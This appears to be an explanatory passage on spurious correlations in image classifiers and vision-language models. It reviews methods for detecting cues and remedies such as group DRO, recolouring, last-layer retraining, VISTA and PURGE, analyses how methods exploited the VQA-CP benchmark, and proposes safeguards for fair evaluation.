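Edited images and matched pairs require a tester to think of the association first. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for associations in models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a text. Their method has four steps:

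1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, such as photographs of people.
2. A language model extracts objects and properties from the captions and merges synonyms.
3. The model under test ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person".
4. The program compares how often each property appears in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection.

If "smiling" appears in 30% of the top images but 18% of all images, its score is +12 points. The program keeps only the scores that stay clearly above or below zero when it repeatedly resamples the collection.

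The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioning model mentions a property in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then

expected observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

With α = 80% and β = 10%, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 14. The difference keeps its sign as long as α is larger than β. Both claims assume that the error rates are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. If the captioning model is more likely to mention smiles in the kinds of portraits that the tested model ranks highly, it could create a difference where none exists. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioning models, which makes this less likely, although those models could share the same bias.

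For the query "person", the model AIMv2 ranked images described as showing Asian women, Asian men or smiling people higher than their share of the collection would predict. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 differences they could compare across several models, 14 had the same sign in both collections, which suggests the differences came largely from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

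They also added a colour cue by turning a random half of a set of television photographs grey, then asked CLIP for "expensive". None of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million. Since the greying was random, the quality of the televisions can't explain the result. The test revealed an association between colour and "expensive" that CLIP already had. A test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with known background cues, is less convincing. The program found frequent words such as "water" and "trees", but a common background isn't evidence that a model links it to a kind of bird.

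A search like this only finds candidate cues, which a tester would then check on a text-answering VLM by editing individual images.

### Separating three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a picture shows a small blue strawberry beside a red apple, and a VLM says the strawberry is red. The model may have relied on the usual colour of strawberries, taken the colour from the apple, or failed to detect the strawberry's colour. These causes all produce the same wrong answer, but changing the picture in different ways distinguishes them.

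| Cause | Control | Result that supports the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A learned association overrides the image | Replace the strawberry with a blue object of the same size that has no usual colour, such as a cup | The VLM now answers "blue" |
| The VLM takes the colour from another object | Make the apple yellow and leave the strawberry alone | The answer changes to "yellow" |
| The VLM can't see the detail | Make the strawberry larger and keep the apple in the picture | The VLM now answers "blue" |

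Cropping the picture to the strawberry would be a poor control because it enlarges the strawberry and removes the apple at the same time. Increasing the resolution of the whole picture isn't enough either. Vo and colleagues found little difference between three image sizes, but an extra leg takes up the same share of the picture at every size.

The counting experiments have no close equivalent of the cup, but a tester could make one by giving an invented creature four or five identical legs and asking how many it has. A VLM that answers five for a five-legged creature but four for a five-legged dog is relying on a learned association between dogs and four legs. If it answers four for both, it has probably missed a leg. The creature should look about as complicated as the dog, since a simpler drawing would also make the legs easier to see.

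The causes can also act together. "Red" is a sensible guess when the strawberry's colour is hard to see, so a learned association may affect the answer only when the image is unclear. Testing the strawberry and the cup at several sizes would show whether this happens. If the VLM gets both colours right once the objects are large, it was using the association to guess a colour it couldn't see clearly. If it still calls a large blue strawberry red but gets the cup right, the association overrides a colour that the VLM can see.

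## Comparing remedies with the test

Researchers can also use a planted association to judge a remedy. They train two copies of a model on the same confounded images, one as usual and one with the remedy. They then compare the copies on aligned and conflicting images. A good remedy raises accuracy on the conflicting images without lowering it on the aligned ones. A control model trained on images with randomised colours shows roughly how much improvement is possible.

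For the comparison to be fair, the remedy must be the only difference between the two copies of the model. Some remedies come with extra information, such as a set of counterexamples. A method that uses 500 counterexamples is likely to beat one that has none, so the ordinary model should get the same 500 images. It therefore helps to group remedies by the information they need.

| Information needed | Remedies |
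|---|---|
| The cue or the true rule | penalties on explanations, recolouring objects in training |
| Which images conflict with the association | group DRO, retraining the last layer, partition-aware unlearning |
| Nothing about the cue | language guidance, separating perception from reasoning |

### Correcting the models on CLEVR-Hans3

Stammer and colleagues corrected both of their models by adding a penalty to the training loss. In most of their experiments, the penalty compares the model's explanation of its answer with a person's description of what should matter:

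penalty = (λ/*N*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *e*ᵢⱼ)².

Here *N* is the number of images, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the importance of input *j* to the model's answer for image *i*. *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that input should matter and 0 if it shouldn't. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts compared with ordinary classification errors.

For the CNN, the inputs in this formula are regions of a Grad-CAM heat map, and *A* is a mask of the objects in the true rule. For the neuro-symbolic model, the inputs are properties of objects, such as "large", "cube" and "grey". The true rule for class 1 requires a large cube and a large cylinder, so any importance given to "grey" adds to the penalty.

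| Model | Information added | All classes, before | All classes, after | Class 1, before | Class 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | masks of the relevant objects | 70.34% | 70.77% | 12% | 12% |
| Neuro-symbolic | the true rules | 81.71% | 91.31% | 52.98% | about 75% (estimate) |
| Neuro-symbolic | "ignore grey" | 81.71% | 83.26% | 52.98% | 83.59% |

The masks left the CNN's colour rule in place because a network that accepts only grey cubes can produce the same heat map as one that accepts any large cube, and so get the same penalty.

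The true rules helped the neuro-symbolic model much more, but they are also much more informative, since anyone who can write them down already knows the solution to the task. The model's explanations also moved closer to the rules, with 73% less total error on the test images. That is weak evidence of a better model, because the penalty trained the model to produce such explanations, and the rise in test accuracy is better evidence. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the object recognition module's output with the true properties of the objects, the corrected model scored almost perfectly, so recognition errors probably account for much of its remaining error.

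The comparison is flawed, though, because the corrected neuro-symbolic model started with a learning rate of 0.001 and the uncorrected one with 0.0001, according to the appendix by Stammer and colleagues. Some of the gain could therefore come from the larger training steps. One could check this by training the uncorrected model at the higher rate, or by adding a penalty with useless feedback, such as an instruction to ignore purple.

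The "ignore grey" instruction is closer to what a researcher might know after finding a cue. It uses a different penalty:

penalty = λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ (*A*ᵢⱼ × ∂/∂*z*ᵢⱼ Σₖ log *p*ᵢₖ)².

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 for the inputs the model should ignore, *z*ᵢⱼ is the input's value, and *p*ᵢₖ is the probability the model gives to class *k*. The penalty grows if a small change in "grey" would change the sum of the log probabilities.

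Class 1 gained about 31 points, but the average over all three classes gained less than 2, so the other two classes must have got worse. Before the correction they averaged (3 × 81.71 − 52.98)/2, or about 96%, and afterwards (3 × 83.26 − 83.59)/2, or about 83%. Neither class depends on grey, so it isn't obvious why they lost 13 points. The model may have started to rely more on the metal sphere, the cue for class 2. If class 3 stayed at 100%, class 2 would have fallen to about 66%. Stammer and colleagues publish no separate scores for these two classes after the correction, so this is a guess.

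The instruction also leaves a loophole. Each object has exactly one of eight colours, so a model can detect grey by checking that the object has none of the other seven. A rule that does this would still accept only grey cubes, but its output wouldn't depend on the "grey" input. Telling the model to ignore all eight colours would close the loophole, but it would also make it impossible to define class 3 correctly, because that class involves blue and yellow spheres.

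The table's 75% estimate assumes that the other two classes scored 99% and 100%, as in the published confusion matrix. Class 1 may therefore have gained more from the short instruction than from the full rules, but the runs vary too much to establish this.

On CLEVR-Hans7, the masks raised the CNN's average from 84.50% to 89.26%, and the true rules raised the neuro-symbolic model's from 90.97% to 94.96%.

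### Recolouring objects during training

If the experimenter knows the cue, the most direct remedy is to remove the association from the training data:

1. Find the object that carries the cue, such as the large cube.
2. With probability *q*, give it a colour drawn at random from all *k* colours.
3. Keep the label and the rest of the image unchanged.
4. Draw new colours on each pass through the data.

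If the association was perfect to begin with, its new strength is

1 − *q* + *q*/*k*.

With eight colours and *q* = 50%, the strength falls to 56.25%. Of the 3,000 class 1 images in CLEVR-Hans3, about 1,310 would then have a cube that isn't grey. With *q* = 100%, the strength is 12.5%, the same as for random colours, and the resulting model is essentially a control model.

With CLEVR scenes, the program can render the object again in its new colour. Photographs are harder to edit, and a common shortcut is to shift the hue of the whole image. Grey has no hue to shift, so the grey cube would stay grey and the cue would remain. The shift would also recolour the blue and yellow spheres in class 3, which would destroy information that the task needs.

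Editing can also introduce a new cue. If only the cubes in class 1 are repainted, and repainting leaves slight marks at their edges, a network can learn to associate those marks with class 1. Repainting objects in every class avoids this.

Removing colour altogether has a more obvious cost, because other questions may ask about it. Suppose that half of a benchmark's questions are about shape and half are about colour. A model that relies on colour to recognise shapes scores 60% on the shape questions and 95% on the colour questions. If retraining without colour raises the first score to 95% but lowers the second to 12.5%, which is chance for eight colours, the average falls from 77.5% to about 54%. A test with only shape questions would record an improvement of 35 points. (These numbers are invented, and real greyscale images would preserve some information about colour through brightness.)

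Yi and colleagues avoided this drawback in NS-VQA by using greyscale images for shape recognition only. That is easy in a system that identifies each property separately. With an ordinary network, one can instead recolour only the objects whose colour doesn't affect the answer, but this requires knowing which ones they are for every question.

### Giving more weight to conflicting images

When the training data contain some conflicting images, a researcher can make them count for more. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study a method called **group DRO**, short for distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO divides the images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue value, and minimises the loss of the worst group:

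minimise over the network's weights: max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*).

Training alternates between giving more weight to the groups on which the network has a high loss and updating the network using the weighted losses. This requires a group label for every training image, but not for new images given to the trained network.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. They also tested it on recognising hair colour in CelebA, a set of portraits in which few blond people are men.

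| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
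| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The network had enough capacity to fit every training image, including the rare ones, many of which it had probably memorised. The loss was therefore close to zero in all groups, and there was no worst group to improve. A strong penalty on large weights, or a shorter training time, prevented this perfect fit, so the network had to accept a higher loss in one group to lower it in another.

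The rows with matching settings exaggerate the gains, because the same restrictions made ordinary training much worse on the rare groups. On Waterbirds, group DRO leads ordinary training by 79 points when both stop early. Ordinary training does best with the standard settings, and group DRO's lead over that score is 26 points. The comparison should use each method's own best settings, chosen on separate data.

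Group DRO can't correct for the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans3 as published, because no class 1 training image satisfies the rule with a large cube of another colour, and an empty group has no loss to upweight. At an association strength of 99%, it would make sense to combine the 30 exceptions into one "not grey" group, since separate groups by colour would each have only about four images, which a network can easily memorise.

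### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier turns the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. If those features already describe both colour and shape, the fault may lie mainly in how the last layer uses them. The remedy is then quite small:

1. Train the network on the confounded images as usual.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every class appears equally often with every cue value.
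4. Train a new last layer on the frozen features of these images.
5. Test the result on different images.

With three classes and eight colours, 20 images of each combination would make a balanced set of 480. A last layer with 256 features and three classes has only 771 parameters, so a small set can be enough to train it.

Uselis and colleagues trained new classifiers on frozen networks, and their results suggest when this remedy should work. The networks' features were good enough once the training set contained about a quarter of the possible combinations, but not when it contained a tenth or less. Ten digits with one fixed colour each cover exactly a tenth. A new last layer would probably help such a network only partly, because the earlier layers never had to learn shape properly.

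A fair test would also use the 480 balanced images in other ways, such as adding them to the original training set or updating the whole network on them. *Stable but Wrong* reported a large improvement from updating networks on just 50 counterexamples. If all of these methods do equally well, the improvement comes from the images, and retraining only the last layer is a way to use them with less computation.

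### Language guidance and separate perception

Researchers often don't know the confounding cue, so a remedy that works without this knowledge would be especially useful. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of using a language model to improve image classifiers. The *explicit* method turns a description of each class into a list of numbers, then trains the image network so that its features for two images are about as similar as the descriptions of their classes. The *implicit* method passes the image features through a frozen part of a language model before they reach the classifier.

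One of their tests is Tinted-CIFAR10, in which each of ten classes of small photographs has its own colour tint.

| Test | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted-CIFAR10 | 16.45% (± 1.81) | 18.24% (± 0.60) | 18.51% (± 1.04) |
| Skewed-CelebA, non-blonde women | 27.74% | 47.67% | 53.84% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 12.53% | 18.16% | 20.16% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 94.84% | 95.12% | 93.41% |

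On the tinted images, guidance added about two points, which is close to the variation between runs of the ordinary network. The explicit method's loss helps explain why, because the language target for each image depends only on its class, which the tint reveals perfectly. A network can match that target using the tint alone, just as it can match the ordinary label.

The gains on Skewed-CelebA, where hair colour is a cue for gender, are much larger. Gowda and colleagues report the implicit method's gain for non-blonde women as 94%, relative to a low starting score. The absolute gain is 26 points, and the final score is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The scores for waterbirds on land remain far below 50%, so the networks still followed the background. The implicit method also used a different optimiser from ordinary training, which makes its contribution harder to isolate.

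VISTA, by Ye and colleagues, separates perception from reasoning. A language model receives the question but not the image. It sends short queries, such as "Is the mug red?", to a frozen VLM, which receives the image but not the original question. The VLM is instructed to reject any query that requires more than simple perception. The language model can send up to 24 queries before it must answer. Ye and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning on 641 questions, with a reward for each correct final answer.

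These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL on SpuriVerse with shuffled answer options, on MMVP, which tests basic visual perception, and on SeedBench, which uses everyday scenes.

| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 37.50% | 51.33% | 75.31% |
| VLM alone, reasoning before it answers | 47.42% | 52.67% | 77.60% |
| VLM alone, after reinforcement learning | 44.52% | 53.33% | 77.96% |
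| VISTA, before training | 46.29% | 46.67% | 68.86% |
| VISTA, after training | 53.79% | 50.00% | 76.40% |

VISTA scores 16 points higher than the VLM alone, but reasoning before answering raises the VLM's score by 10 points even without VISTA. The remaining 6 points are a better estimate of what the new design and its training add. VISTA also has more capacity than the VLM alone because it includes a second model with 7 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues let the VLM answer every query, the SpuriVerse score fell to 51.37% and the SeedBench score rose to 77.33%. The rejection rule therefore accounts for only about 2 points of the SpuriVerse gain, and it lowers the score on ordinary scenes by about 1 point.

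In an examination of the reasoning for 30 SpuriVerse questions, about 77% of VISTA's explanations avoided the misleading cue, compared with 43% for the VLM that reasoned by itself. This fits the accuracy scores, though 30 questions is a small sample.

VISTA's design can't correct a cue that affects perception. If the VLM has learned to call red cubes "cylinders", it will give the language model a wrong answer to a simple question. In a human review of 100 wrong answers, 56% of the errors came from the VLM. A planted colour-shape association would be a good further test, because it would show whether VISTA helps when the mistake occurs before the reasoning starts.

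### Unlearning an association

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PURGE, which tries to remove an association from a finished model. In its most successful version, a language model first suggests background cues that might go with an object, and a detector finds them in the images. The program then builds two sets:

- The **retain set** contains images with the object but without the cue.
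- The **forget set** contains images with the cue but without the object.

Training preserves the answer "yes, the object is there" on the retain set and makes that answer less likely on the forget set. The most successful loss for the second part is

(2λ/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*_new/*p*_old)^β),

where *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities of "yes" before and after the update, and β controls how sharply the penalty responds to their ratio. The penalty approaches zero as the new probability does.

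PURGE raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 79.6%, compared with 73.7% for group DRO. Its average accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 83.3% for group DRO. But Sagawa's group DRO networks reached 84.6% and 86.0% in the worst group with strong restrictions on training. Those results came from a different network, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the strength of a baseline matters. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP on the PURGE data reached 77.1% in the worst group. The unlearning loss may therefore add only a few points to worst-group accuracy, although its advantage over fine-tuning in average accuracy is nearly 10 points.

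The method also reduced errors in text-answering VLMs. When an image showed an object's usual surroundings without the object, the original model wrongly reported the object 56% to 65% of the time. After unlearning, the rate was 12% to 23%. On MM-SpuBench, a benchmark of misleading cues, LLaVA improved from 59.7% to either 71.9% or 78.3%. The two figures come from different tables, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

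According to the PURGE paper, the method should work less well when the cue and the object are hard to separate. The grey cube is an extreme case because the retain set would need large cubes that aren't grey, and under a fixed association the relevant training images contain none.

Another problem is that a model could fit the two sets by reversing its old rule and answering yes whenever it doesn't detect the cue, because in the combined sets the object is present exactly when the cue is absent. A test with only conflicting images wouldn't reveal this, but worst-group accuracy also covers the aligned images, so PURGE's scores on Waterbirds suggest that it didn't happen on a large scale.

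### How methods exploited VQA-CP

Something similar happened with VQA-CP (for Changing Priors), a benchmark that penalises models for relying on common answers. Its creators sorted the questions about photographs in VQA v2 into 65 types by their first few words. They then grouped the questions by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to training or test. As a result, the usual answer to a type of question in training is often rare in the test.

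*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that the answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training. If 90% of the answers to one type of question are "yes" in training, most are likely to be "no" in the test. A method can exploit this reversal without getting better at using the image.

They demonstrated this with deliberately useless methods. The simplest ignores the image and picks an answer at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the answer's frequency in training. If "yes" makes up 90% of the training answers and 10% of the test answers, this method picks "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 90% of the time. Its expected test accuracy is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%.

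A second method always discards the trained UpDown model's highest-scoring answer. A third, more serious method pairs each question with a random photograph during training and penalises the model if it still gives the correct answer. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

| Method | Test, yes/no | Test, numbers | Test, other | Test, all | Held-out training questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
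| UpDown | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| UpDown without its favourite answer | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| UpDown with random photographs, λ = 5 | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 51.15% | 59.28% |
| UpDown with random photographs, λ = 12 | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |

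The random method beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the previous best was 72.78%, and on number questions, where it was 31.12%. With λ = 12, the third method also had the highest overall score, above the previous best of 52.01%. Compared with ordinary UpDown, it gained 41 points on yes/no questions but only a quarter of a point on "other" questions, where guessing is much harder. Its accuracy on questions like those in training fell by more than 10 points.

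VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. These practices made the problem hard to notice. They favour methods that reverse the frequencies, even if the methods weren't designed to do so. Teney and colleagues did the same on purpose, to show how high the scores could go.

Researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary questions only after retraining their models on VQA v2. VQA v2 has more balanced answers, so a method has less to reverse. After this retraining, the third method with λ = 12 scored only 2.7 points below UpDown, but it had lost 10.5 points on held-out questions from its original training data.

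The two-colour version of Colored MNIST has the same weakness. A network that always gives the opposite of what the colour indicates would score 90% on the test images, while one that reads every digit correctly would score 75%. A score well above 75% therefore suggests that the network is relying on colour.

### Safeguards for a fair comparison

Developers can exploit a known shift only if they can predict it. An organiser can therefore prepare several test sets and keep their associations secret. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and two colours, three sets are enough to expose a reversed rule:

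| Rule | Association kept | Colours randomised | Colours swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores colour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows colour | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reverses colour | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

A model that applied the reversed rule and a model that ignored colour would both get a perfect score on a benchmark that used only the swapped set.

The secret sets should also vary the cue. Teney and colleagues point out that VQA-CP tests only one kind of correlation, and recommend testing several kinds at different strengths. With CLEVR scenes, one training set could tie the class to colour, another to material and a third to position. This would distinguish remedies that work only when someone names the cue, which can still be useful, from those that work without that help. At least one training set should have no planted cue, to test whether the remedy does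 harm when there is nothing to correct.

Developers should choose settings using a separate set of conflicting images, with different cues from those in the final test. For example, they could tune on grey cubes and test on metal spheres. If they have no conflicting images for tuning, they can use a held-out part of the confounded training data. Either way, the ordinary model should get the same data and as much tuning as the remedy.

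Finally, researchers should evaluate the same trained model on both the altered test and a test with ordinary images. For VQA-CP, Teney and colleagues recommend holding back 8,000 training questions for the ordinary test. If the remedy targets colour, that test should include questions about colour, since a model that can no longer distinguish red from blue may still do very well on questions about shape.
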